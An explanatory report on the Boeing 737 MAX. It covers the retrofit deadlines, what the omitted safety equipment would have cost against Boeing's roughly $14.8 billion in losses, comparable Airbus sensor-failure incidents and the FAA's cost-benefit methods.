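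The deadlines in the 2022 law run from that second approval. From October 2027 the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate, the document each aircraft needs to fly, to a MAX whose design lacks the new equipment. From October 2029 nobody may operate an older MAX that has not been modified. The 737-7 also needs the retrofit, although the FAA approved it only eleven weeks before the 737-10.

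Congress tied both dates to the 737-10's approval instead of naming a year, so each delay to the new aircraft also delayed the added protection for the old ones. Boeing had told EASA in early 2021 that it could develop the angle-of-attack system within two years. The last unmodified MAX may now fly until eleven years after the Lion Air crash. Installation had to wait until engineers finished the equipment and regulators approved it, but a fixed date would have given Boeing a reason to certify the system separately, ahead of the 737-10.

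By December 2026 the retrofit could barely have begun. The FAA's December 2025 notice *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* told airlines to expect Boeing's instructions for installing the hardware, including a new cockpit panel, only after the 737-10 was approved. The FAA must also approve the changes separately for each of the other MAX models. It advised airlines to carry out the instructions already available at their earliest suitable maintenance visit, and it plans to monitor whether US-registered aircraft meet the deadline. Until an airline modifies its aircraft, a bad vane can still shake the control column and make the instruments on one side read wrong, and the crew must handle it with the 2020 checklists and training.

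Airlines elsewhere depend on their own regulators. Johnsson and Slutsken (2026) reported in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* that Canada and EASA were in the final stages of reviewing the 737-10 in early December. Transport Canada had been flying the aircraft near Seattle and expected to finish in early 2027 if Boeing met all Canadian requirements. A person familiar with the review expected Canada to finish before EASA, which would allow Boeing to deliver the first 737-10 to the Canadian airline WestJet.

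## Did leaving the equipment out save money?

Leaving equipment off the 737 MAX saved Boeing money only until the second crash. The grounding that followed cost the company at least $14.8 billion, while a mechanic can install the corrected MCAS software in about an hour. The size of the loss doesn't prove that Boeing made a bad choice, because a manufacturer has to choose its equipment before it knows which faults will cause accidents. A fairer test is how likely an accident had to be for the equipment to pay for itself.

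### What the equipment would have cost

The best public cost estimates come from the directive that ended the grounding. The FAA calculated the cost of each repair as labor at $85 an hour plus the price of any parts.

| Item | Public figure | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS software that compares the two vanes | $85 per aircraft to install | Cost of writing and testing it |
| Display software for the AOA DISAGREE alert | $85 per aircraft to install | Cost of writing and testing it |
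| New pages in the flight manual | $85 per aircraft | |
| Calibration test of both vanes | $850 per aircraft | |
| Rewiring of the stabilizer motor | Up to $10,505 per aircraft | |
| Enhanced angle-of-attack system and stick-shaker switch | None | Development and retrofit |
| Synthetic airspeed, separate MCAS light | None | Everything |
| Simulator training | Southwest's $1 million discount per aircraft | Cost to other airlines |

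The repairs cost at most $11,610 per aircraft, or about $836,000 for the 72 MAXs then on the US register. Without the rewiring, which corrects a possible short circuit that played no part in the crashes, they cost $1,105 per aircraft. The FAA had no cost estimate for the test flight that each aircraft had to make before carrying passengers again. Boeing told the agency that its warranty might cover some or all of the work.

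These figures cover only installation. Writing the software, testing it and getting it approved cost far more, but Boeing has not published that amount separately. The nearest public figure is in its 2021 annual report (Boeing, 2022), which lists additional expenses from the grounding of $328 million in 2019, $416 million in 2020 and $175 million in 2021. The $919 million total covers software updates and pilot training, but also the storage of undelivered aircraft and write-downs in their value. It therefore probably overstates the cost of the software and training, although Boeing may have recorded some of the engineering work elsewhere.

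The Southwest discount is the only public price for the training that Boeing was trying to avoid, but it reflects what one large customer could negotiate rather than what the training would have cost. Regulators eventually required simulator training for every airline pilot on the MAX, so Boeing did not avoid it.

### What the crashes cost Boeing

The largest loss was compensation to airlines that could not fly their MAXs or did not receive the ones they had ordered. Boeing recorded an $8.26 billion charge for this in 2019, after subtracting $500 million from its insurers, and another $498 million in 2020. Small corrections over the next three years brought the total to $8.7 billion. Boeing settled part of the compensation by lowering the price of later deliveries instead of paying cash.

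Boeing also stopped building the MAX in January 2020 and restarted slowly that May. It still had to pay workers and maintain buildings while the factory was nearly idle. Boeing charged these "abnormal production costs" against its earnings as they arose, recording $2.57 billion in 2020 and $1.89 billion in 2021.

| Loss | Years | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to airlines, after insurance | 2019–2023 | 8.70 |
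| Abnormal production costs | 2020–2021 | 4.45 |
| Storage, write-downs, pilot training and software | 2019–2021 | 0.92 |
| Criminal penalty and fund for victims' families | 2020 | 0.74 |
| Total | | 14.8 |

The last accounting charge comes from Boeing's January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, which settled a criminal case for conspiracy to defraud the United States. The agreement required payments of $2.51 billion, but $1.77 billion of that was compensation to airlines, for which Boeing had already set money aside. Only the $243.6 million penalty and the $500 million for the victims' families were new. Boeing paid airlines about $7 billion in cash from 2019 to 2022, according to its annual reports, but that money came from the same reserve, so adding it to the total would count it twice. At the end of 2022 Boeing still owed them $1.9 billion.

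Boeing's overall losses are a poor measure of the damage from the MAX. The company lost $16.7 billion from 2019 to 2021, but those years included the pandemic, a $6.5 billion charge on the 777X and a $3.5 billion charge on the 787. The pandemic also makes the charges for the MAX hard to interpret. It delayed Boeing's return to normal production, which added to the cost of the idle factory. It probably reduced compensation to airlines, since those that had parked much of their fleets needed the missing aircraft less.

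Other estimates are higher. In August 2020, Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Requiring Key Boeing 737 MAX Design Changes* put the cost of the crisis at more than $19 billion, before Boeing had recorded several of the charges in the table. Boeing's accounting method for its airliners may explain much of the difference. It spreads the cost of a program over thousands of aircraft, so some of the expense of a slowdown lowers the profit on later deliveries instead of appearing as a separate charge. Borrowing and the delays to the 737-7 and 737-10 also cost money, but nobody outside Boeing can say how much of this the crashes caused.

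The legal total is incomplete too, because it omits a further agreement with the Justice Department in 2025 and Boeing's settlements with victims' families, many of them confidential and some covered by insurance. The $14.8 billion is therefore a minimum for what Boeing lost. Boeing's *Segment and Revenue Information* reports another $443 million charge in 2024 for compensation to MAX customers, but this should not be added because it followed the blowout of a fuselage panel that January, which had nothing to do with MCAS.

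### Did Boeing lose the orders for good?

Customers cancelled aircraft orders worth $34.6 billion in 2020, most of them for the MAX. The number of 737s on firm order but not yet delivered fell from 4,398 to 3,282 that year, partly because Boeing stopped counting orders it no longer considered certain.

The $34.6 billion is the price of the cancelled aircraft, so adding it to the losses would overstate them. Boeing's airliner division had an operating margin of 13.6 percent in 2018, its last full year before the grounding. At that margin, the cancelled orders would have earned about $4.7 billion in operating profit.

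Even that probably overstates the permanent loss. Boeing's *2024 annual report* stated that the MAX was sold out through the end of the decade, so other airlines have taken the production slots that cancellations left open. In January 2026, Boeing (2026) reported a record company-wide backlog of $682 billion, including more than 6,100 airliners.

Boeing's deliveries of the 737 family fell from 580 aircraft in 2018 to 127 in 2019 and 43 in 2020. Its order book is full, so it will eventually sell many of the aircraft it did not build then. The main losses are the delay and any sales that went to Airbus. Neither amount is public, so the total above leaves out lost orders.

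### How likely an accident had to be

A fix pays for itself if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost. The break-even probability is the number of aircraft, multiplied by the cost per aircraft and divided by the loss from an accident:

*p* = (*N* × *c*) / *L*

The calculation below is for software that compares the two vanes. It uses a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, as the FAA assumed in its 2018 risk estimate. The low case includes only the $1,105 for installation, manual changes and vane tests. The middle case treats the whole $919 million as the cost of software and training, or about $191,000 per aircraft. The high case assumes that the change would have cost Boeing $1 million per aircraft, as if every customer had Southwest's contract and the software had stopped their pilots from flying both versions of the 737.

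| Case | Cost for the fleet | Break-even if an accident costs $14.8 billion | Break-even if it costs $7.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $5.3 million | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Middle | $919 million | 6% | 12% |
| High | $4.8 billion | 32% | 65% |

The last column splits the loss equally between the two crashes. This is arbitrary, because the cost came almost entirely from the grounding, and a single accident might or might not lead to a grounding.

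The middle case is the most realistic, although it probably still overstates the cost. The low case leaves out the necessary cost of development. The high case is hard to believe because the software would only have shut off a function that almost never operates, so pilots would rarely have noticed the change.

These percentages are easier to interpret as the share of crews that would have to lose the aircraft for the software to pay for itself. The FAA's 2018 figures imply about 1,540 false activations of MCAS over the life of the fleet. In the middle case, with a loss of $14.8 billion, the software pays for itself if more than about one crew in 24,000 loses the aircraft. In the high case, the threshold is one in 4,000. The FAA assumed one in 100, which makes the software a good investment even at $4.8 billion.

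Boeing's safety assessment assumed that crews would cope every time, so it predicted effectively no accidents. A fix that prevents no accidents can't recover its cost, so a finance department working from that assessment could have done this calculation correctly and still rejected the second vane. A simulator test with ordinary airline crews could have corrected the assumption for much less than $919 million.

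For a large fleet, a manufacturer could save money by fixing a fault that is allowed under the certification rules. The limit for a catastrophic failure is once in a billion flight hours. If a fault caused crashes at that rate and each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the same fleet would have about a 35 percent chance of at least one such crash over its life. That chance is well above the break-even point in the middle case.

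### Limits of the calculation

The MAX is in this comparison because it crashed. Manufacturers turn down many proposals for extra equipment, and most aircraft without that equipment never have the accident it would have prevented. If Boeing had accepted 100 proposals at $919 million each, it would have spent $92 billion, about six times what it lost over the MAX. The size of the loss therefore justifies spending money on faults with a realistic chance of causing an accident, but not on everything that engineers suggest. Boeing had warnings about the fault in the MAX, including the test pilot in 2012 who took more than ten seconds to react.

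The case for a fix is also weaker because a manufacturer pays for development at the start, while an accident may be decades away. If a company discounts future losses by 7 percent a year, it values a loss 15 years away at about 36 percent of its eventual size. That would raise the break-even point in the middle case from 6 percent to about 17 percent. The MAX's first crash came in its second year of service, but nobody could have predicted that timing.

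A fix may also fail to prevent the accident. If it works half the time, the break-even probability doubles. This matters little for comparing the two vanes, which would probably have prevented both crashes. It matters more for the AOA DISAGREE alert, but that alert was very cheap. Installing its software on 4,800 aircraft would cost $408,000 at the FAA's rate, and Boeing already had a working version. Even if the alert prevented only one such accident in ten, it would pay for itself at an accident probability of about one in 3,600, leaving aside the modest cost of keeping the software correct.

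A modern alerting display is much harder to justify this way. At Boeing's estimate of $10 billion, it would need about a two-in-three chance of preventing a loss as large as the MAX's to be worth the cost. That estimate covered a whole redesign, so it doesn't show whether Boeing could have afforded a second sensor input. The MAX losses don't prove that the display was worth buying, because it is uncertain whether the display would have prevented the crashes.

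The most serious limit is that a company's losses are only part of what everyone lost. The $500 million for the families is about $1.4 million for each of the 346 people killed, much less than the value US regulators place on preventing a death. Private settlements add to that, but insurers pay part of them. Taxpayers also bore some of the cost. By August 2020, FAA staff had spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the MAX, Claims Journal reported. At the directive's rate of $85 an hour, that is $5.1 million, about what it would cost to install the software and manual changes and test the vanes on all 4,800 aircraft.

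Without the grounding, Boeing would have had much less financial reason to fix MCAS. If the criminal penalty and the families' fund had been its only losses, an accident would have cost it $744 million, less than the $919 million in the middle case, so the fix would not have paid for itself even if a crash had been certain. A single accident can cost a manufacturer little while its aircraft keep flying. In 2018, the year of the Lion Air crash, Boeing delivered 806 airliners and made an operating profit of $12 billion. Most of its later losses came from regulators grounding the MAX, so a manufacturer that expects regulators to act slowly has less reason to pay for safety equipment in advance.

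## Do aircraft with more sensors and alerts avoid these failures?

Extra sensors protect an aircraft well when one fails, but much less well when several fail together. Each MAX crash began with one bad angle-of-attack vane. Airbus airliners have three of these vanes, so their accidents and near misses are a good test of whether a third vane would be enough. On two Airbus flights, two vanes froze at once and the computers used the wrong readings. On another, one faulty unit sent false data that got past a filter, and on a fourth, ice blocked all three speed probes.

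### How Airbus aircraft use three vanes

The A320 and the larger A330 are fly-by-wire aircraft: pilots move a sidestick, and computers work out how far to move the control surfaces. In their usual mode, called normal law, the computers also enforce limits. If the angle of attack reaches a threshold, a function called high angle-of-attack protection lowers the nose to hold the angle there, though the pilot can pull back on the sidestick to raise it a little further, up to a fixed maximum. If the computers lose too much data, they change to alternate law, which keeps only some of the protections, or to direct law, which has none.

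Each vane feeds its own air data reference unit (ADR), and the ADRs pass the readings to two elevator aileron computers (ELACs). In its interim report on a Lufthansa incident, the German accident investigation bureau, BFU (2015), explained that the ELACs compare each reading with the average of all three and reject any ADR whose reading is too far from it. While vanes 1 and 2 both pass, the ELACs use only those two, and vane 3 serves as a check. If one vane read 21 degrees too high, as one did on Lion Air Flight 610, its reading would stand out from the other two.

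### Two frozen vanes

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flew an A320 from Perpignan in southern France to check its systems before returning it to its owner. FlightGlobal reported that a maintenance company had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering the vanes, and that water had entered at least two of them. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* records that vanes 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at 32,000 feet and did not move again.

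About an hour later, the crew slowed the aircraft at low altitude to show that the angle-of-attack protection worked. The frozen vanes still indicated the small angle of attack from cruise, so the protection did not activate. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

The frozen vanes were only part of the cause. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper by BEA investigators, says the crew was demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. BEA's statement of cause, copied in the pilots' forum thread *Airbus crash/training flight*, adds that the crew ignored the speeds in their test programme, which would have had them stop before the stall. They also did not notice that the stabilizer had reached its nose-up limit, or correct it with the trim wheel.

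On Lufthansa Flight 1829, two frozen vanes had the opposite effect. The A321 left Bilbao in rain on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. About eight minutes after takeoff, vanes 1 and 2 froze at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, which were normal angles at the time. But the threshold for the protection falls as an aircraft speeds up. By 08:03:52 it had fallen to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen value of about 4.5 that the computers were using.

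The captain saw the band that marks the threshold rising quickly on the speed display. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate. That is a sensible response to a real stall risk, but in this case it lowered the threshold further. When he disconnected the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down. He pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet, after losing about 4,000 feet.

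A minute after the nose dropped, the ELACs rejected ADR 3, the only one with a working vane. If the true angle was 1 degree, for example, the readings of 4.2, 4.6 and 1 would average about 3.3, and the correct reading would be the farthest from that average. An alert comparing vanes 1 and 2 would also have stayed off, because they differed by only 0.4 degrees.

### Switching off air data

After levelling off, the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level. The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook. They exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians, who could see the three vane readings in an automatic report from the aircraft. The technicians first suggested switching off ADR 3. The crew did so, but it changed nothing because the ELACs had already rejected its data.

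The technicians then worked out that the other two vanes were probably frozen. At 08:59 the crew switched off ADR 2. That left the ELACs with one source, so they changed to alternate law, which turned off the protection. The crew no longer had to hold the stick back, and the autopilot worked again. The crew needed 55 minutes and help from the ground to find this fix.

Airbus had written a similar procedure two years earlier. In 2012 all three vanes on an A330 stuck during a climb, which also set off the protection. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2012-0264-E* (2012) reported that conical plates installed with the vanes might have contributed. EASA had required plates of similar design on A320s, and it withdrew that requirement. If the plates caused the failure, a required part had given all three vanes the same weakness.

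The A320 version of the procedure, Airbus' *Temporary Revision TR286* (2012), told pilots to leave one ADR on and turn off two if the nose kept dropping with the stick fully back. It also listed earlier signs on the speed display and warned pilots not to accelerate. The procedure would work on vanes frozen for any reason, but EASA required it only on aircraft with the conical plates, a suspected cause, and told airlines to remove it once they had installed flat ones.

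After the Lufthansa incident, EASA ordered a similar procedure for every aircraft in the A320, A330 and A340 families. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2014-0267-E* (2014), which covered the A330 and A340, warned that in the worst case even full backward stick might not stop the nose-down movement. EASA responded to a dangerous automatic function by adding a procedure to the flight manual, as the FAA did after the Lion Air crash.

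EASA had better reason to rely on pilots. The fault needed two vanes to stick at the same angle, which is much rarer than one bad vane. The crew only had to turn off two units and did not have to trim by hand against heavy forces. But EASA's *AD 2019-0309* (2019) shows that this interim procedure was still useful on unmodified A320s five years later.

Switching off the air data also has a price, because the aircraft loses its protection against a real stall.

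### False data that passed the filter

A third vane does not help if the software handles the readings badly. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units, which contain the ADRs, began sending false values. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' final report, the faulty unit probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another. The faulty unit also marked the false angles of attack as valid, as the signal units on the two MAXs did.

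The A330's computers normally averaged the readings from vanes 1 and 2. If one of them suddenly differed from the other two readings, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single brief spike, but not spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because the computers stopped using the stored value just as a new false reading arrived.

For example, if the true angle was 2 degrees and the false reading was 50, their average would be 26, far into a stall, while the middle value of the three readings would still be 2. The other two units worked correctly throughout, so the aircraft had enough good data, and the fault was in how the software combined it.

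The computers pushed the nose down for less than two seconds, but that threw most of the people without seat belts to the ceiling. The event injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. The aircraft pitched down again, less severely, two minutes and 41 seconds later.

Airbus did not find the gap in the filter during its reviews and tests in 1991 and 1992. The ATSB counted one such upset in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. It thought a worse outcome very unlikely and classed the effect as hazardous, for which the limit is about one occurrence in 10 million flight hours. The design therefore met the numerical standard, but Airbus still rewrote the filter.

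The classification looks better justified than Boeing's for MCAS, because the command ended by itself and the result did not depend on how fast the pilots reacted.

### Ice in all three speed probes

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an A330, was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its pitot probes and all three gave unreliable speeds. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the computers then worked as designed. They rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and changed to a control law with fewer protections.

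The startled pilot at the controls raised the nose steeply while trying to level the wings. The crew recognised that they had lost reliable airspeed but did not carry out the checklist for it. Without the angle-of-attack protection, the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

Before the crash of Air France Flight 447, Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes had deficiencies. Air France had begun modifications two days earlier, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. EASA had studied earlier icing events and confirmed how serious the failure was, but decided not to require new probes. Although EASA asked more of Boeing than the FAA did after the MAX crashes, it had not always been the stricter regulator. Better probes would have directly addressed icing, the common cause of the failures, while a fourth probe of the same type would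 probably have iced over with the others.

Airbus offered a different kind of protection against lost airspeed, the Back-Up Speed Scale. When the crew turns off all three ADRs, this display replaces the normal speed scale with colored bands based on angle of attack, and the pilot adjusts pitch and power to stay in the green band. It is a good example of design diversity because ice in the pitot probes does not affect the vanes that supply the display. The system was optional for airlines (pilots' forum thread *AF 447 Thread No. 12*).

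Even if the Air France crew had had the display, it would have been of limited use in cruise. Airbus advises against using it above 25,000 feet, and the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet when its speed readings failed. A wing stalls at a smaller angle at high Mach numbers (speeds relative to the speed of sound), and with the ADRs off the computers cannot adjust the warning for this. The green band could therefore include unsafe angles.

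BEA recommended that EASA and the FAA consider requiring an angle-of-attack indicator in the cockpit, FLYING reported. Airliners cruise close to the angle at which the stall warning starts in alternate law, and BEA argued that only a direct reading would let a crew understand the situation quickly. The vanes on Flight 447 measured an angle above 35 degrees as the aircraft fell, which an indicator could have shown the crew.

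It is less certain that the pilots would have used an angle-of-attack indicator. AVweb reports that the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that the pilots never mentioned it. An indicator also gives wrong readings when its vane is faulty, and on the Lufthansa flight it would have shown a steady, believable 4.5 degrees. The recommendation was still reasonable, because an indicator would help when the airspeed readings fail and the vanes still work, but it does little to protect against a faulty vane.

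### The A320 recall of November 2025

In the most recent failure, on 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces the American investigators' records. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* states that the nose stayed down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, probably while one flight-control computer (ELAC) was handing over to the other. An alert would not have helped, because the event was over before anyone could have read it.

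On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The weakness was in software version L104, used in one type of ELAC. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* notes that Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight.

A particle from space can flip a bit in a chip, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that airliners mainly guard against this by having several channels do the same calculation, so that the unaffected channels outvote the corrupted one. Software can add protection by keeping three copies of important values. Daniels, a software engineer who worked on the A380's landing gear, suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not check and the software did not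 protect well enough. He says this is a guess. When he wrote, Airbus had not published the exact cause and the American investigation was still open.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) describes the worst case as an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength. EASA's original order, issued the same day as Airbus's announcement, required airlines to replace or modify every affected ELAC before the aircraft next carried passengers. Most could reload the previous software version, L103+.

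| Feature of the recall | Figure |
|---|---|
| Aircraft potentially affected | About 6,000, more than half of the A320 family in service |
| Time from incident to order | 29 days |
| Work per aircraft | About 3 hours |
| US aircraft affected | About 550 of 2,007 |
| Labor cost in the FAA's estimate | $255 per aircraft |
| Aircraft left to modify on 1 December | Fewer than 100 |

Airlines therefore modified more than 98 percent of the 6,000 recalled A320 jets within three days. The work went faster than expected, according to *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025), a Reuters report in Dawn. Some older aircraft needed different hardware, ch-aviation (2025) reported. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) gives no cost for parts because the agency had no reliable figure. At the FAA's rate, labor for all 6,000 aircraft would cost about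 $1.5 million, excluding cancelled flights and replacement computers.

The regulators acted much more firmly than the FAA had in November 2018, when it let the MAX keep flying after a crash that killed 189 people. They also had an easier choice, because Airbus could return to earlier software that had already worked well in service. Boeing had no earlier version of MCAS to return to, so the FAA could only ground the MAX or rely on pilots until Boeing finished a new one.

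### Comparison with the 737 MAX

The events differ mainly in how many parts had to fail, and in how much control the crew kept.

| Event | What failed | Effect | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL Airways 888T, 2008 | Two of three vanes froze | Protection did not act in a real stall | 7 |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | One of three data units sent false spikes | Two short nose-down movements | 0 |
| Air France 447, 2009 | All three speed probes iced | Autopilot disconnected, protections reduced | 228 |
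| Lufthansa 1829, 2014 | Two of three vanes froze | Continuous nose-down command | 0 |
| JetBlue 1230, 2025 | Flight control data, probably corrupted | Nose down for four or five seconds | 0 |
| Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302, 2018–2019 | The one vane that MCAS used | Repeated nose-down commands | 346 |

None of the Airbus cases repeats the MAX fault, in which a steady false reading from one vane caused the aircraft to push its nose down. Voting among three vanes should have rejected the faulty vane in both MAX accidents, but comparing the two vanes the aircraft already had would also have caught the fault. The Airbus record therefore supports checking one sensor against another more strongly than it supports adding a third vane to the 737.

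Accident reports also make voting look worse than it is. Investigators write long reports about the rare flights on which voting fails, but when a computer correctly rejects a bad vane, the result may be only a maintenance entry. BFU collected airlines' data on how often single vanes stuck in flight, but the analyses used different methods, and its interim report gives no rate.

Overall accident rates for Airbus and Boeing aircraft can't measure the value of a third vane, because the aircraft also differ in their controls, age and use. A narrower comparison counts only the cases in which false angle-of-attack data made the computers push the nose down. The A330 and A340 had two known cases, Qantas 72 and the 2012 incident, in at least 28 million flight hours, or at most about one per 14 million hours. The MAX had flown roughly 900,000 hours by the second crash, and two bad vanes had set off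 MCAS in that time, or about one per 450,000 hours.

That makes the MAX's rate about 30 times higher. There are only two cases on each side, though, and some Airbus incidents may be missing from the count. Long-haul aircraft such as the A330 also take off less often per flight hour, so they encounter fewer birds in that time. The gap is large enough to suggest that checking sensors against each other helps a great deal, but the figure of 30 is not a reliable measure of how much.

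Comparing vane readings with airspeed could have exposed the frozen vanes on the XL Airways and Lufthansa flights. When an aircraft in level flight speeds up by 10 percent, the lift coefficient it needs falls by about 17 percent, so its angle of attack must fall too. A vane that does not move as speed rises is therefore suspect, even if another vane agrees with it. Synthetic airspeed, which Boeing decided not to put on the MAX, uses the same principle.

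Backup computers also need to differ from each other. The A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), but airlines had loaded the same software into both, so both had the same weakness. The aircraft also has three spoiler elevator computers of a different type, which EASA's order did not cover.

Pilots need a way to disconnect the automation because no check will catch every fault. The Lufthansa crew could remove the false protection and still fly normally with the sidestick and autopilot, but the Ethiopian crew had to give up electric trim to stop MCAS. Disconnection can also be dangerous. In the Air France accident, it left the pilots flying by hand at high altitude with fewer protections, no reliable speed and little idea what had gone wrong. Pilots therefore need to have practised flying the aircraft in the condition that disconnection leaves it in.

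Altitude also helped the Lufthansa crew, who lost 4,000 feet and had 27,000 left. The Ethiopian aircraft was little more than 1,000 feet above the airport when MCAS first acted.

In *Airbus AoA*, the security consultant Ken Munro (2022) saw echoes of MCAS in the Lufthansa incident. Boeing could have seen the resemblance much earlier. EASA published its warning about false angle-of-attack data and an unstoppable nose-down command in December 2014, fifteen months before Boeing made MCAS more powerful. When Boeing's engineers decided in June 2016 that a false high reading needed no redesign, they had a recent public example of how badly such a reading could affect an aircraft with three vanes.

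## How does the FAA price required equipment, and have its past judgments held up?

Airbus chose to fit three vanes, and much of the extra safety equipment on airliners is also voluntary. To force airlines or manufacturers to add something, the FAA normally has to show that the benefits justify the cost, which means putting a price on the lives the equipment would save. Its past judgments have been mixed. The terrain warnings it required in 2000 have worked well, and its refusal to require angle-of-attack displays was probably reasonable on the evidence. But after a fatal 737 crash in 2009, the FAA took more than five years to order a fix for every 737 with the same fault.

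### The price of a prevented death

The U.S. Department of Transportation explains in *Economic Values Used in Analyses* that every proposed and final transportation rule needs an economic analysis. For an equipment rule, analysts add up what airlines would pay to buy, install and maintain the equipment and to train people on it. They then estimate how many accidents the fleet would have without the equipment, what share it would prevent, and what those accidents would cost.

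Deaths account for most of the cost of a fatal accident. Analysts calculate that cost by multiplying the number of deaths by the "value of a statistical life", which the department currently sets at $14.2 million in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The figure does not price any particular person's life. *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people trade money against small risks when they choose jobs and buy products, and economists infer the value from those choices. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

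The Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $2.5 million in 1993, according to its memorandum *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). By 2012 it used $9.1 million. Consumer prices have a little more than doubled since 1993, so the value has grown about two and a half times in real terms. Equipment that looked too expensive in the 1990s could therefore pass a cost-benefit test today at the same real price and with the same accident record. At the current value of about $14 million, the 346 deaths in the MAX crashes come to about $4.9 billion, an amount that does not appear in Boeing's accounts.

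Analysts discount benefits that arrive years later, and agencies have long used rates of 3 and 7 percent a year under federal guidance. At 7 percent, preventing a death 20 years from now counts for about $3.7 million today, and at 3 percent for about $7.9 million.

This invented example shows the method. Suppose the FAA considers requiring a new voice alert on 4,000 airliners at $50,000 each, for a total of $200 million. Each accident the alert is meant to prevent would kill 100 people and destroy $80 million of property, a total loss valued at $1.5 billion. If the fleet would otherwise have one such accident every 20 years and the alert would prevent 40 percent of them, it would save $30 million a year on average. The table shows what 20 years of savings are worth today under three sets of assumptions.

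| Assumption | Savings a year | Value today at 7% | Value today at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accident in 20 years, alert stops 40% | $30 million | $318 million | $446 million |
| One accident in 20 years, alert stops 20% | $15 million | $159 million | $223 million |
| One accident in 50 years, alert stops 40% | $12 million | $127 million | $179 million |

With the assumptions in the top row, the alert is worth its $200 million cost at either discount rate. If it prevents only 20 percent of the accidents, it is worth the cost at 3 percent but not at 7. If the accidents are rarer, it isn't worth the cost at either rate. The result usually depends on these two estimates, and both are uncertain. Nobody can tell from the records whether a fleet will have such an accident every 20 years or every 50, and pilots' reactions to a new alert are hard to predict.

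### Why directives escape the test

Airworthiness directives are different because the FAA has already found the aircraft unsafe before it issues one. It therefore publishes the cost of the correction but does not estimate the value of its benefits.

The FAA can issue a directive even when its cost estimate omits the main expense, as it did in 2014 for older 737s. It ordered airlines to replace or rework one computer on 497 US aircraft and estimated the cost at $42,245, which covered an hour's labor for each aircraft but not the computers. A member of the public, Kevin Lee, objected that the manufacturer was not upgrading them for free and that the true cost would be much higher. The FAA replied that airlines could get the part in several ways, and it kept its figure. Leaving out the main expense could reverse the conclusion of a cost-benefit analysis, but it did not affect this directive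 because the FAA did not have to compare the cost with anything.

Cost still affects how long airlines have to comply. The FAA considered the urgency of the fault, the supply of parts and the usual maintenance schedule, and gave them three years.

The most important question for any proposed fix is whether the FAA calls the existing design unsafe. If it does, the fix is compulsory, and the price mostly affects the deadline. If it does not, supporters have to show that the fix pays for itself, using accident rates that are often close to zero. The FAA had gone years without calling the fault behind the 2014 directive unsafe.

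### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines 737-800 carrying 135 people crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) describes how one faulty sensor started the accident.

The 737 has two radio altimeters. Its autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, used the left one unless its reading was marked as faulty. During the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of minus 8 feet and marked it as valid. Because the flaps were out and the height was apparently below 27 feet, the autothrottle entered the mode for the last moments of a landing and cut the engines to idle.

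The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, which was correct. It kept the aircraft on its path to the runway by raising the nose, and the speed dropped. The crew had joined that path from above, so at first they expected low power and a falling speed, and they were still working through the landing checklist. Nobody noticed that the speed had fallen below the selected 144 knots until the stick shaker started at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain then took over and the autothrottle pulled them back. Nine seconds after the warning, the throttles went fully forward. By then the aircraft had stalled and was about 350 feet above the ground.

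Like MCAS, the autothrottle acted on one sensor's false reading while a second sensor had the right one. In both cases Boeing relied on pilots to catch the fault. In 2003 an airline had reported that the same thing happened on two approaches, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. Boeing's safety review board considered the reports in June 2004 and, after a statistical analysis and simulator tests, concluded that they did not amount to a safety problem. It reasoned in part that pilots had enough warnings to step in.

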